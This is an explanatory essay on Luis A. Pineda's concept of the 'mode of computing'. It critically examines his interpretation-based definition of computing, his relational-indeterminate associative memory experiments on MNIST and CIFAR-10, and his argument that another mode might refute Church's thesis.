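# Luis A. Pineda on the mode of computing and natural computing

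## Pineda's definition of computing and of its modes

Luis Alberto Pineda Cortés, a computer scientist at the National Autonomous University of Mexico (UNAM), introduced the "mode of computing" in 2018 as a concept in the theory of computation and the philosophy of mind. Pineda holds that computing is a relation between a process that turns one representation into another and someone who interprets those representations. He calls the process the mode. Digital computers use one mode, the step-by-step manipulation of symbols, and he argues that there are others. If the brain computes at all, which he leaves open, it may use a mode that nobody has yet identified.

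Pineda has a doctorate from the University of Edinburgh and holds a senior research post at IIMAS, UNAM's institute for applied mathematics and systems. UNAM's staff record, *LUIS ALBERTO PINEDA CORTES*, lists publications on topics including service robots, a speech corpus of Mexican Spanish, and, in a recent series, associative memory.

### Turing machines, Church's thesis and Newell's levels

Alan Turing modeled his 1936 machine on a person calculating on squared paper. It has a tape of cells, each of which holds one symbol or a blank, a scanner that sits over one cell, and a finite number of internal states. For a given state and scanned symbol, a fixed table lists one action (write a symbol, or move one cell left or right) and the next state. The machine halts when the table has no entry for its current state and scanned symbol.

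A small working example has four entries. In state A, if the machine reads a 1, it moves right and stays in A; if it reads a blank, it writes 1 and enters B. In state B, if it reads a 1, it moves left and stays in B; if it reads a blank, it moves right and enters C. State C has no entries, so the machine halts there. If it starts on the leftmost symbol of 111, it leaves 1111 on the tape and halts on the leftmost symbol.

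Church's thesis, also called the Church-Turing thesis, is the claim that Turing machines compute every function a person could compute by following a rule, given enough time and paper. It is hard to prove because "what a person could compute by following a rule" is an informal notion. The main evidence for it is that other general formalisms, such as the logician Alonzo Church's lambda calculus, compute exactly the same functions as Turing machines. Pineda ties the thesis to what he calls effective algorithms, step-by-step procedures that finish for every argument of the function they compute.

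The third piece of background comes from Allen Newell, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, who proposed in 1982 that a computer has several levels of description, each with its own terms and laws. The lowest level is physical phenomena, followed by devices, electronic circuits, logic circuits and the machine's architecture. The symbol level comes next, where programs manipulate symbols. The top level, the knowledge level, describes the system by what it knows. Its only law is a principle of rationality: the system does what its knowledge indicates will serve its goals.

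### How the idea developed

The phrase "mode of computing" first appears in Pineda's *A Distributed Extension of the Turing Machine* (2018), a preprint about a machine that stores information in overlapping form. Pineda uses it there to distinguish machines that manipulate symbols from machines that exploit some other physical process. A second preprint, *The Mode of Computing* (2019), is mainly about the idea, and the Spanish-language book *Racionalidad Computacional* (Pineda Cortés, 2021) uses it in a theory of rational decisions. A heavily revised version of the 2019 text appeared in the journal *Cognitive Systems Research* as *The mode of computing* (Pineda, 2024). Pineda's latest statement of the idea is a short preprint, *Representation and Interpretation in Artificial and Natural Computing* (2025).

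Pineda's premise about interpretation is there from the start, but his list of modes changes. In 2018 he wrote that his new machine "augments" the symbolic mode. By 2019 he was treating the same kind of machine as a separate mode, though what it does had not changed. This reclassification bears on what makes two modes different.

### No computation without an interpreter

For Pineda, a representation is a set of marks on a physical medium that someone interprets as having content. Without interpreters, the marks would be inert matter, like riverbed stones wrinkled by flowing water. He adds that computers, unlike other machines, do nothing but transform representations. It follows that "there is no computation without representation and interpretation", as Pineda put it in 2024.

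Pineda's example is the string 111, which means three in tally marks, seven in binary, and one hundred and eleven in decimal. The reader also has to know which direction to read in and where the scanner is when the machine starts and stops. The strings on the tape between the start and the stop don't need to mean anything.

The function that the four-entry machine above computes depends on the convention for reading its tape. For someone who reads tallies, the machine has added one to three. For someone who reads binary, it has turned 7 into 15, computing 2*x* + 1. For someone who reads decimal, it has turned 111 into 1,111, computing 10*x* + 1. The tape and the table are the same in all three cases, so nothing inside the machine determines which function it computes.

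Pineda classes the thermostat as ordinary machinery, along with the speed controllers on trains and ships, because in his view it neither represents anything nor transforms representations. It turns on the heating whether or not anyone interprets it. He treats the many processors in a modern car the same way, since a car that contains them is still a car. In 2019 he had already applied this reasoning to the flip-flop, a two-state circuit that can be part of either a computer or a control device. He held that whether a flip-flop takes part in a computation depends on whether someone interprets the circuit around it.

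On Pineda's definition, then, whether a device computes depends on how people use it, not on its mechanism. This has some odd results. Pineda lists sensors and transducers as computing devices, so a thermometer that someone reads computes, while a thermostat containing the same thermometer does not. A chip that runs one fixed program could compute on a laboratory bench and stop computing once an engineer solders it into an engine. Pineda seems willing to accept this, and it isn't incoherent, since whether a piece of metal is money also depends on what people do with it.

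Pineda is less clear about how much interpretation he requires. In the 2024 paper he writes that people must interpret the input and output, but also that the conventions exist to guarantee that they *can*. If someone must actually interpret the output, a payroll program has computed nothing when nobody opens the file. If it is enough that someone could, then anything a person could read as a calculation qualifies, including a falling stone, because the distance it falls grows with the square of the time. Pineda doesn't choose between these readings in his texts, and the choice matters for his reply to critics.

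### From the symbol level to the mode of computing

Pineda makes two changes to Newell's hierarchy, the first of which concerns the top level. He reads Newell as committed to computers that understand and are conscious, since the knowledge level emerges from the symbols in the machine. (The step to consciousness is Pineda's inference, which he writes "can be elicited" from what Newell and his collaborator Herbert Simon claimed.) Pineda rejects this and makes the knowledge level human knowledge. Everything from the symbol level down stays in the machine, and the meaning of the symbols is in the people who use it. Newell's levels all describe one system, whereas Pineda's top level belongs to a different entity from the rest, at least for the machines that people build. In natural computing, if there is any, the same agent would carry out the computation and interpret it.

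The second change is to the level just below. If the symbols get their meaning from outside, what is interpreted need not be a string of symbols and could be a voltage, a marked table or the state of a quantum system. Pineda therefore replaces the symbol level with a more general one, the mode of computing, of which symbol manipulation is one case. In the 2024 wording, a mode is the physical device or artefact, artificial or natural, that maps the representation of a function's argument onto the representation of its value. The levels that programmers know, such as a C program, the assembly code below it and the binary below that, are sub-levels of one mode. A mode that does not use symbols may need a symbolic interface so that people can enter the input and read the result.

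These are the modes he names most often:

| Mode | How it gets from input to output | Why Pineda sets it apart |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic | Follows instructions that manipulate symbols | The reference case: Turing machines, digital computers and the neural networks that run on them |
| Table | Finds the argument's column, then the marked cell, then the row | One short procedure serves every function in table form and always ends |
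| Relational-indeterminate | Picks at random among several values related to the input | The choice is not determined in advance |
| Analogue | Lets a physical quantity such as a voltage evolve | Almost instant, with no discrete procedure |
| Quantum | Lets a quantum system evolve | He classes it with the analogue devices |
| Neuromorphic | Uses brain-inspired hardware, for instance with memristive materials | No symbol manipulation |

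Pineda calls his list of modes open-ended. A neural network that runs on an ordinary computer is a set of matrix operations, and he counts it as a Turing machine. The same network in dedicated hardware could belong to another mode.

The distinctions between modes can be fine, as table computing shows. Pineda lists four contrasts with the Turing machine. A table lists a function's values, whereas an algorithm describes how to find them. Table computing also uses a single procedure for all functions, that procedure always stops, and the table's cells could in principle all work at once. A table can also be used backwards, from a value to its arguments, without a new program. But in 2024 Pineda concedes that table lookup can be thought of as a Turing machine with the table as its tape. Table computing is then a separate mode because of the way it works, since it produces no value that a Turing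 machine could not.

### Quantum computers as a test case

Pineda gives no explicit rule for when two modes are different. His definition doesn't help much, because it refers to a "strategy, device or artifact" in 2019, a physical device in 2024 and a "method or process" in 2025. If hardware determined the mode, relay and transistor computers would have different modes, which he plainly doesn't intend. Quantum computers are a good place to look for the rule, since they are the most developed alternative on his list.

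Pineda gives the same reason in 2019, 2021 and 2024 for placing analogue computers outside the algorithmic mode. He argues that an analogue electrical computer produces its output almost at once and does not in any sense follow a well-defined series of steps. He says that quantum computers are also analogue, and that "quantum algorithm" is therefore an informal phrase.

This fits some quantum devices fairly well, such as annealers, which let a physical system drift towards a state that encodes the answer. It does not fit the standard circuit model, in which a program is a finite list of gates, each acting on a few qubits (the quantum counterpart of bits) in a stated order, with measurements that yield the answer. An ordinary computer can write out the list. Grover's search algorithm, for example, is a discrete procedure with a definite number of steps. It finds one marked item among *N* by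 repeating the same pair of operations about 0.79 × √*N* times, and running it past that point gives a worse answer. A defender of Pineda could reply that each gate is really a continuous physical change, but so is the switching of a transistor, and by that standard a laptop would be an analogue computer.

Turing machines and quantum computers don't differ in which functions they can compute, because a Turing machine can simulate any quantum circuit. It keeps a list of the numbers that describe the quantum state and updates the list gate by gate, to whatever precision the user wants. But the state of *n* qubits takes 2<sup>*n*</sup> numbers, about 10<sup>15</sup> for 50 qubits, and all known general simulation methods take exponential time. Pineda granted in 2018 that digital computers can carry out analogue and quantum computations by a suitable discrete approximation.

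The 2025 preprint suggests another possible rule. In it, Pineda counts the probabilistic Turing machine, whose table gives each possible action a probability, as a separate mode, even though it computes no additional functions. He argues that neither it nor the ordinary Turing machine reduces to the other without losing information or bringing some in from outside. Turning the probabilistic machine into an ordinary one by dropping the probabilities does lose information, but another reduction is available. If the probabilities are fractions, an ordinary Turing machine can write them on its tape and calculate the exact chance of every outcome after any given number of steps, which loses no information even though the machine makes no random choices.

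Efficiency looks like a better criterion for distinguishing modes. Suppose two modes differ when one cannot simulate the other without an exponential slowdown. Quantum computing would then very probably be a mode of its own, for a much better reason than the one Pineda gives. But the list would shrink. Table lookup would drop out, because a Turing machine with the table on its tape can scan it in a time that grows modestly with the table's size, and many complexity theorists expect that random choices would drop out too. The alternative is to keep the long list and let "mode" mean any recognisably different way of transforming a representation. That is closer to how Pineda uses the word and is harmless as a classification, but new modes would be easy to come by, and we would learn little about what something can do by showing that it uses a different one.

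### Accounts of computing that do without meaning

The main objection to the premise about interpreters comes from philosophers who define computation without appeal to meaning. On Gualtiero Piccinini's mechanistic account, as Joe Dewhurst sets it out in *Rejecting the Received View*, a computing system consists of strings of digits and processors that manipulate them. A digit is a type of physical state, and no one has to take it to stand for anything. Two states are the same digit if every processor of a given kind treats them the same way.

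Dewhurst's best example is an electronic gate that the philosopher Mark Sprevak had used to argue for the opposite conclusion. The gate outputs 5 volts when both inputs are at 5 volts, and 0 volts otherwise. It is an AND gate if 5 volts means 1, and an OR gate if 5 volts means 0. Sprevak concludes that one needs at least a minimal kind of content to say what the gate computes. Dewhurst answers that the pattern of voltages already identifies the computation, and that people add the labels "AND" and "OR" afterwards.

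The same answer applies to 111. The four-entry machine adds a stroke to a string of strokes, and on the mechanistic account that is the whole computation. Whether it is also "plus one" or "double and add one" depends on how the reader interprets the strings. So Pineda's example shows that the numerical function depends on a convention, but not that nothing is computed until someone adopts one.

The mechanistic account has drawbacks too. Sprevak asks about two internally identical machines, one that plays chess and one that predicts the stock market. Many people would say that they compute different things in one sense and the same thing in another, but Dewhurst can only say that they compute the same thing. He must also say that two machines with sufficiently different internal structures perform different computations, even if they give the same answers to the same questions. He accepts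 both results to keep an objective standard.

Dewhurst and Pineda both think that if computing requires representation, then what a machine computes depends on an observer. Dewhurst treats this as a reason to drop the requirement, whereas Pineda accepts the dependence on an observer as part of what computing is.

Pineda replies in the 2024 paper that the word "computing" would otherwise lose its content. If computing were an objective property of mechanisms, he argues, machines would go on computing after every human and animal had died. Organs would also compute, as would arbitrary physical and chemical processes, up to the universe as a whole. He aims this argument at views that leave interpretation out altogether and does not discuss the details of Piccinini's account.

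The first consequence shouldn't trouble a mechanist, who will say that an adding machine with nobody left to read it is still adding, in the sense of moving digits about by rule. The charge of emptiness is more serious, but the mechanistic account seems to escape most of it, since stomachs and thunderstorms have no strings of digits. It does include some things that Pineda wants to exclude. A ribosome, the part of a cell that builds proteins, works along a string of chemical units three at a time and treats each triplet of a given type alike, which looks a lot like a processor working on digits. That makes the class of computers wider than Pineda's, but far from universal. Hilary Putnam and John Searle had argued that observers can find computation almost anywhere they choose to look, and Dewhurst says only in a footnote that he feels the mechanistic account can avoid the full weight of this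 argument. He would still need to show that the grouping of physical states into digits does not depend on an observer.

Pineda is open to a similar objection. On a loose reading of his premise, any physical process is a potential computer that needs only someone to interpret it, so the falling stone counts again. On a strict reading, the stone does not count until somebody uses it to find the square of a number, but neither does a machine producing a payroll file that nobody reads.

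### An interpreter that need not be conscious

Abstraction/representation theory takes a position between the two. Its fullest application to biology is *Abstraction and Representation in Living Organisms* (2017), by Horsman, Kendon, the computer scientist Susan Stepney and colleagues. They define computing as running a physical device to find out how an abstract process would end. To add 01 and 10 in binary, a user encodes the problem, sets a device to the corresponding physical state, lets it run, and reads its final state as 11. This works if the physical and abstract processes lead to the same result, within some margin of error, and the user has good reason to trust that they will.

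Like Pineda, Horsman and colleagues insist on a representing entity. It must be physical and part of the system. This lets them answer whether a falling stone computes. A system includes the representing entity when somebody *uses* it as a computer, but not when somebody merely describes it as computing after the fact.

Unlike Pineda, they do not require the entity to be conscious, or even to have a brain. They require the physical carrier of the information to be arbitrary, so that a different material could have led to the same outcome. They conclude that the genetic code and bacteria steering towards food by chemical signals meet this requirement, but photosynthesis does not. Pineda would set the boundary differently. He asks whether a sunflower that turns with the sun communicates with it or merely undergoes a chemical reaction to light, and he finds no evidence of experience outside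 humans and animals with a sufficiently developed nervous system.

The arbitrariness test may be too broad. A thermostat can signal "too cold" with a bent strip of metal, a tilting drop of mercury or a voltage, and the heating comes on in each case. Horsman and colleagues would have to explain why the bacterium is a representing entity and the thermostat is not. Even so, their theory separates two claims that Pineda combines: that computing needs an interpreter, and that the interpreter must have a mind. He derives the second from his definition of a representation, which treats the content that someone reads into the marks as mental content. A reader who accepts only the first claim could still count a bacterium as an interpreter.

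## A memory model built on a different mode of computing

Relational-indeterminate computing is the alternative mode that Pineda has turned into working programs, so it best shows what a change of mode means in practice. He was already suggesting in 2018 that a general theory of computing should allow indeterminate formats and measure their entropy. He and his colleagues have since built a series of memory systems on that idea.

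### Relations instead of functions

A function gives each argument at most one value, but a relation can give it several. In *Entropy, Computing and Rationality*, Pineda (2020) proposes a machine that computes relations directly by picking at random among the values the relation allows.

When the relation is finite, the medium is the same kind of table as in table computing, with arguments as columns and values as rows, except that a column can have several marks. An object such as an image enters the table as a list of features with one value each, so it has one mark per column. Pineda defines three operations on these tables:

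- Abstraction merges two tables, so that a cell has a mark if either table had one there. The memory stores objects this way.
- Containment checks whether every marked cell of a cue also has a mark in the memory. The memory recognises objects this way, and a single missing mark is enough for it to reject the cue.
- Reduction retrieves an object. If the cue passes the containment check, the machine goes through the columns and picks one marked value in each at random, from a distribution centred on the cue's own value. If the cue fails the check, there is no result.

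Only reduction involves chance. Pineda measures how indeterminate a table is by its computational entropy, *e* = (1/*n*) Σ log<sub>2</sub> μ<sub>*i*</sub>, where *n* is the number of columns and μ<sub>*i*</sub> is the number of marked values in column *i*. An empty column counts as having one. The entropy is the average number of bits needed to choose one marked value in a column, and it is zero for an ordinary function. Any marked value in one column can be combined with any marked value in the others, so the number of functions in the table is the product of the μ<sub>*i*</sub>, which equals 2<sup>*en*</sup>.

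Suppose a memory has three features, each with a value from 1 to 3, and someone stores (1,2,3) and (1,3,2) in it:

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value 3 | | ● | ● |
| Value 2 | | ● | ● |
| Value 1 | ● | | |

The columns hold one, two and two values, so *e* = (0 + 1 + 1)/3 = 2/3, and the table contains 2<sup>2</sup> = 4 functions. The memory recognises (1,2,2) and (1,3,3), although neither was stored. It rejects (2,2,3), because the first column has no mark for the value 2. If the cue is (1,2,3), retrieval can return any of the four functions, though (1,2,3) is the most likely.

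Whether this is good depends on what the triples stand for. If they describe two ways of writing a 7, (1,2,2) may well be a third, and the memory has generalised. But if they record what two guests ate for dinner, (1,2,2) is a meal nobody had, and the memory has produced a false recollection. The memory performs the same operations in both cases. Storing (1,2,2) and (1,3,3) would have produced the same table, so nobody could tell from the table which pair was stored.

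In this example, 2<sup>*en*</sup> is four, which is the number of objects the memory would accept. Only two were stored, so *Entropic associative memory for real world images* (Hernández, Morales and Pineda, 2024) incorrectly gives 2<sup>*en*</sup> as the number of objects stored. If all nine cells had marks, the formula would give 27, and the memory would accept every possible object, so it would hold no information about which ones were stored.

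### Experiments on handwritten digits

*An entropic associative memory* (Pineda, Fuentes and Morales, 2021) reported the first full test. The team used MNIST, a standard collection of 70,000 images of handwritten digits. One neural network, the encoder, reduced each image to 64 features, and another, the decoder, turned features back into an image. The team trained the networks on 57% of the images, filled the memory with 33% and tested it on the remaining 10%, rotating the images among these shares over ten runs. Each digit had its own table with 64 columns and between 1 and 512 rows.

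They scored the memory by precision (the share of the images it accepts that are right) and recall (the share of the images it should accept that it does accept). A table with a single row accepts every image, so its precision was 10% and its recall 100%. Precision was satisfactory with 32 or more rows, but recall fell in very fine tables. The team then filled the 64-by-32 tables in steps, from 1% of the storage set to all of it. Recall started very low and rose quickly, while precision fell slightly.

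They also covered the top half of the test digits. The strict containment check rejected many of them, so they let up to three of the 64 features fail. The memory then accepted more of the half-hidden digits but made more mistakes, and a 2 could come back as a 2, a 6 or perhaps a 4.

Pineda sums up such results as an "entropy trade-off". At low entropy the memory is precise but misses a lot, at high entropy it accepts too much, and in between it works well. But entropy alone doesn't predict recall in the 2021 data. Adding images raised both entropy and recall, while adding rows raised entropy but eventually lowered recall. Recall seems to depend on how much of the table the marks fill. The tension between precision and recall also isn't specific to this mode of computing, since any filter with adjustable strictness has it.

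### Photographs, and digits paired with letters

Morales, Hernández and colleagues (2022) extended the system to letters in *Entropic associative memory for manuscript symbols*. Later versions replace each mark with a count of how many stored objects used the cell, so every column becomes a probability distribution. To retrieve an object, the system multiplies each distribution by a bell curve centred on the cue and draws a value from the result.

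Hernández and colleagues tested this version on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour photographs of animals and vehicles in ten classes. They stored 12,000 of them in one table of 1,024 columns and 16 rows. The table cannot classify images, so a separate neural network classified the ones retrieved from it. The network's output matched the class of the cue 66.97% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

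The score is weaker evidence for the memory than it looks. Hernández and colleagues note that with so few rows and such a narrow bell curve, retrieval most likely returns the cue itself, rounded to the table's levels. The score therefore depends heavily on how well the classifier classifies rounded cues. Without the memory, the classifier reached 72.27% on 512 features and did better with more features.

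They also report that 36 megabytes of images fit into a 32-kilobyte table, a compression ratio of 1,125. The table holds about 22 bits per image, far too few to rebuild a photograph, so most of the detail in a retrieved picture has to come from the cue and the decoder.

In another experiment, Hernández and colleagues used each retrieved image as the next cue. One chain went from deer to cat, cat, dog, cat and deer, and by the sixth step all the images were noise. They regard the early steps as associations, somewhat like one memory prompting another. A more mundane explanation is that random errors accumulate and the classifier has to assign a label to every image, even pure noise, which it often labelled a frog.

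The newest version stores pairs. Morales and Pineda (2025), in *The missing cue problem in hetero associative memory retrieval*, matched handwritten digits with handwritten letters (0 with T, 1 with O, and so on), so that either should bring back the other. The pairs go into a four-dimensional table, from which a digit selects a two-dimensional table of letter features. But retrieval normally centres its random choice on a cue, and here there is no cue for the letter. They tried three ways round this:

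| Method | How it picks the letter | Digit to letter, precision / recall | Letter to digit, precision / recall | Time per test run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Makes one random draw | 44% / 40% | 35% / 34% | 3 minutes |
| Sample and test | Draws 128 candidates, traces each back to the digit side and keeps the best match | 58% / 53% | 52% / 50% | 1.9 hours |
| Search | Also improves the candidates by small changes | 59% / 59% | 60% / 60% | 12.8 hours |

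Guessing would score about 10%, so the table clearly holds the pairings. The classifier that judged the results was right about 96% of the time on ordinary digits and 97% on letters, so most of the errors come from the memory. The best scores required searching through roughly 900 candidates per retrieval, although Hernández and colleagues had listed working without search as a property of the design. The memory also had to tell correct pairs from mismatched ones in a test with equal numbers of each. Its precision was about 65% and its recall about 70%, so it was right roughly two-thirds of the time, compared with half for guessing.

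The team contrasts its design with neural-network memories, above all the 1982 model by the physicist John Hopfield, in which a partial cue starts a process that settles on a stored pattern. Pineda and colleagues argue that such networks only reproduce what they have stored and have no direct way to reject an unfamiliar cue. Rejection does look like a strength of the table design. In the 2021 tests, the encoder and decoder on their own always drew some digit, however poor the input, whereas the memory could return nothing. The claim that the networks only reproduce stored patterns is less convincing, because Hopfield networks also settle on blends of those patterns, though their users usually treat the blends as faults. The digit and photograph experiments did not test a rival memory on the same images, so the comparison is still conceptual.

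### Random steps and ambiguous pictures

In the 2025 preprint, Pineda distinguishes indeterminacy of process from indeterminacy of representation. A process is indeterminate when the machine has more than one possible action for the same state and symbol. His main example is the probabilistic Turing machine, whose entropy is an average over all pairs of state and symbol. At zero entropy it is an ordinary Turing machine. Pineda equates the opposite extreme, where all actions are equally likely, with the nondeterministic Turing machine of complexity theory. That isn't quite right, because a nondeterministic machine accepts an input if any possible run accepts it, however improbable that run is.

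A representation is indeterminate when its marks have no unique reading. Pineda's example is the duck-rabbit, a drawing discussed by the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein that people can see as either a duck or a rabbit. Pineda also classes the associative memory as indeterminate. Stored objects lose their identity in the table, and a cue brings out one of them, much as context leads a viewer to see the duck.

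The memory probably does not belong there. The three-column table above is unambiguous as a relation, and ambiguous only about which functions were stored in it. Reduction is the random step. The same table and cue can produce different results, which is how Pineda himself describes an indeterminate process. A probabilistic Turing machine with the table on its tape could work through the columns and make the same random draws.

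In his 2024 paper, Pineda argues that ordinary programs with random inputs stay within the Turing machine paradigm, because the random number is just a hidden argument of the function. The same is true of reduction. If the machine in the example receives two coin tosses along with the cue, one for each open column, its output is fully determined. Pineda responds by treating the choice as genuinely indeterminate and saying that the machine computes a relation rather than a function. In 2020 he described this as a more general interpretation convention. But a new convention can change what a machine computes, as it did with the string 111, without changing how the machine transforms representations, and that transformation defines its mode.

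Pineda also argues that a Turing machine can compute a relation by computing its functions one by one, but that treating them as independent objects loses the information in their overlaps. The small example suggests that the table loses information that the list of stored functions keeps, since anyone with the list can draw the table and count every overlap, but nobody can recover the list from the table.

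### Simulation and hardware

Pineda objects to a common claim about neural networks, that their representations are distributed, with each unit of memory helping to represent many objects and each object using many units. He says that on a computer with conventional memory this property is "only simulated". By that standard, his own memory model has only been simulated too, since all these experiments ran on ordinary computers. He replies that suitable hardware would make the property real, and in 2020 he expected no great difficulty in building it with existing circuit technology.

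The reply doesn't set the memory apart from neural networks because, as Pineda accepts, engineers can also build those in dedicated hardware. It is also hard to see what the hardware would make actual. In the desktop version of the example, the cell for value 3 of feature 2 belongs to two of the four functions, and it would belong to the same two on a special chip. If that is what "distributed" means, the simulation already has the property.

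A chip would be faster because it could check all the cells at once, and a physical noise source could supply random numbers that do not come from a formula. Both could be useful, but a 64-by-32 table has only 2,048 cells, and an ordinary processor can check them one at a time. The delay grows only in proportion to the size of the table, so efficiency gives no reason to count relational-indeterminate computing as a separate mode. It is a separate mode only in the loose sense that it works in a recognisably different way.

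### Whether the results bear on brains

Pineda calls the brain an entropic machine, and he and his colleagues present the memory as a model of natural memory. Like human memory, it retrieves by content rather than by address, and it reconstructs what it retrieves. The experiments so far show that the design works on small images, but they provide very little evidence about brains. They do not compare the memory's errors with people's, or its tables with recordings of neural activity. The design also relies on neural networks to turn pixels into features. Like people, the memory produces false recollections, but so do other memories that store their contents on top of one another.

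The design implies a prediction that psychologists could test. Its tables don't record which features occurred together, so after storing (1,2,3) and (1,3,2) once each, the memory accepts (1,2,2) just as readily as the two originals, whether the tables hold counts or simple marks. If people who had studied two such items recognised them more reliably than a recombination of their features, human memory would have to keep some record of which features occurred together.

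## Whether another mode could compute more than a Turing machine

Table lookup and quantum computing both work differently from a Turing machine, but neither can compute a function that a Turing machine cannot. The claim that some other mode could is much stronger. Pineda does not say that he has found such a mode, but in the 2025 preprint he describes what it would have to do and argues that its discovery would refute Church's thesis.

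### The halting problem

The standard example of a function that no Turing machine can compute is the one that determines whether a given machine will ever stop. The four-entry machine that adds a stroke to 111 stops. A machine whose only instruction is to move right whenever it reads a blank never stops on a blank tape. Other cases are much harder to decide. For example, a machine could search the even numbers above 2 for one that is not the sum of two primes, and halt if it found one. Anyone who knew whether it halts would know whether Goldbach's conjecture, that no such number exists, is true.

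Running a machine is not a general method for finding out whether it halts, because a machine that is still going after a billion steps might stop at the next one. An argument that goes back to Turing's 1936 paper shows that no Turing machine can settle every case. Suppose there were a Turing machine H that, given the description of any machine and an input, always output the right answer, yes or no. Then one could build a machine D that takes a machine's description and uses H to determine whether that machine halts when given its own description. D loops forever if the answer is yes and halts if it is no. Given its own description, D therefore halts if and only if it does not halt. This is a contradiction, so H cannot exist.

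The same holds for machines that start on a blank tape, since a machine can begin by writing its own input. Given a numbered list of all Turing machines, the halting function *h*(*n*) is 1 if machine *n* halts on a blank tape and 0 if it doesn't. It has exactly one value for every *n*, but no effective algorithm computes it.

Pineda wrote in 2024 that if the Turing machine is the most powerful machine, a "Halting-Machine" cannot exist. The proof shows only that no Turing machine can solve the halting problem. He wants to question the further claim that nothing else can solve it either.

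Procedures that are certain to stop, such as table lookup, avoid the problem. But Petters and Jung (2024), in *We should only look for the Computational Mind*, point out that no formalism whose programs always stop can cover every function that has an effective algorithm. Suppose its programs are numbered, and define a function whose value at *n* is one more than the result of program *n* on input *n*. This function is easy to compute, but it differs from every program in the formalism on at least one input. A formalism that covers all functions with effective algorithms must therefore include some programs that never halt.

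### Is it a mistake to compare modes?

In the 2024 paper, Pineda argues that "more powerful" can mean many things. The Turing machine is better for proving theorems about computing, and the architecture of an ordinary computer is better for getting work done, though both compute the same functions. Analogue computers are very fast but compute only a specific set of functions and have no memory. He writes that one can compare modes on a particular property, such as speed, but that "comparing different modes of computing in general is a category mistake". A category mistake treats something as a kind of thing it isn't, such as by asking what colour Tuesday is.

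In 2025 Pineda drops the qualification. He writes that a mode with a different notion of computing might do things that a Turing machine cannot, but that the two "could not be compared". Yet in the next sentence of the abstract he compares them, saying that another mode would have to compute functions that lack an effective algorithm to be more powerful than the algorithmic mode. These statements are inconsistent. If the modes could not be compared, a device that computed *h* would not count against Church's thesis.

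The 2024 version allows a comparison. The set of functions a mode computes is a particular property, like speed, so two modes that both turn arguments into values can be compared on it. The "category mistake" claim is then only that modes have no single overall ranking, which is true but modest. Pineda also notes that Church's thesis is about functions and so does not apply to a mode that computes relations. That seems fair, but it also means that such a mode can't refute the thesis by returning random values.

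### Functions with finitely many arguments

Pineda first tests the thesis on functions with finitely many arguments and values, and he shows how to number all of them. The code for a function has one digit per argument, which gives the number of that argument's value, or 0 if it has none. With 4 arguments and 7 possible values, each digit has eight possibilities, so there are 8<sup>4</sup> = 4,096 functions, from 0000, which has no values, to 7777. The function coded 1247 assigns value 1 to the first argument, 2 to the second, 4 to the third and 7 to the fourth. In base 8, 1247 is 512 + 128 + 32 + 7 = 679, and since the count starts at 0000, this is function number 680. With *n* arguments and *m* values there are (*m* + 1)<sup>*n*</sup> functions.

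To get a single list, Pineda puts the table sizes in order and numbers the functions in each table after all those in earlier tables. The table with 4 arguments and 7 values comes 52nd, and the tables before it contain 292,881 functions, so function 680 in that table is number 293,561 overall. An ordinary program can convert a function's table to its number and back.

Pineda accepts that Church's thesis holds trivially for all these functions, since anyone can compute them by reading the values off the table. But he suggests that many have so little structure that they may have no "non-trivial" algorithm. If so, a table could still compute them, but the thesis would fail in what he calls a non-trivial sense.

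Church's thesis doesn't require an algorithm to be clever, though, and Pineda concedes that table lookup is an algorithm. A patternless function has no description much shorter than its table. The usual measure is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces the table. With 1,000 arguments and 7 values, the table takes 3,000 bits, and there are 2<sup>3000</sup> such tables. Fewer than 2<sup>2990</sup> programs are more than ten bits shorter than the table, so fewer than one function in a thousand has such a program. The great majority of these functions are therefore patternless. They take a lot of memory to store, but they are all computable.

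Pineda adds that the halting problem for finite functions would be solvable if one could work out a function's number from the text of its algorithm, which he thinks is very unlikely. A Turing machine cannot do this in general, because each 0 in the code marks an argument for which the algorithm gives no value, and filling in the zeros requires already knowing where the algorithm fails to halt.

### The computational demon

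Infinite functions are where another mode might do more. Pineda makes the case in 2025 with a thought experiment:

1. A "computational demon" can compute every function instantly. It knows everything, like the being that Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined, and it can act on matter, like James Clerk Maxwell's demon. It reads a function and an argument and writes down the value, or a mark if there is none.
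2. The demon has one helper for each function and passes the work to the right one.
3. *R* is the set of helpers that compute computable functions. It includes the helpers for all finite functions, since a table is enough for those, and for all infinite functions that have an effective algorithm.
4. Other infinite functions have so little structure that nobody can define or name them. Nobody can ask for them either, so their helpers stay locked in a room forever, outside *R*.
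5. Some infinite functions have a definition but no effective algorithm. Their helpers compute them in some unknown mode, and these helpers are in *R*. Ω is one such function.
6. *R* is therefore larger than the set of helpers whose functions have an effective algorithm, and Church's thesis is false in the thought experiment. A real device that did what Ω's helper does would refute it in fact.

Functions that nobody can define must exist, because definitions are finite strings, which can be listed, while the functions on an infinite domain are too numerous to list. Pineda has the demon produce them by choosing each value at random from an infinite set, with every value equally likely. Strictly, this is impossible, because equal probabilities for infinitely many values cannot add up to one, but endless coin tosses would do just as well. He also suggests that functions produced at low entropy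 are very likely to have an algorithm. This is wrong for functions on an infinite domain, because even if a coin lands heads 99% of the time, the probability that some algorithm generates the whole endless series of tosses is zero.

The halting function *h* is a good candidate for Ω, since its definition takes one sentence and no Turing machine computes it.

The argument goes wrong when Pineda adds Ω's helper to *R*. At first, a function counts as computable if it has an effective algorithm, and the helper doesn't qualify by that standard. Pineda includes it because it computes Ω. But the helpers in the locked room also compute their functions, and Ω differs from those functions only in that people can define it. *R* has become the set of helpers for definable functions. The halting problem already shows that this set is larger than the set of helpers for functions with an effective algorithm,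 and this is compatible with Church's thesis.

The demon doesn't show that any unknown mode is possible either, because Pineda simply stipulates that it can compute everything. The only remaining example is the real device.

### What a real device would refute

What a device for *h* would refute depends on which claim goes by the name of Church's thesis. Pineda lists three broader claims that the philosopher Jack Copeland distinguishes:

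| Claim | Content | Would a device for *h* refute it? |
|---|---|---|
| Church's thesis, narrow form | A Turing machine computes every function that a person could compute by following a rule | No |
| Maximality thesis | A Turing machine computes every function that machines can generate | Yes |
| Simulation thesis | Turing's results imply that a Turing machine can simulate the brain, or any physical or biological system | Yes |
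| Physical Church-Turing thesis | A Turing machine can simulate any physical computing device that any civilisation designs | Yes |

The device would not refute the narrow thesis, which is about what people can compute by following rules, one small step at a time. Someone who types a question into the device and copies out the answer is not computing *h* in this way.

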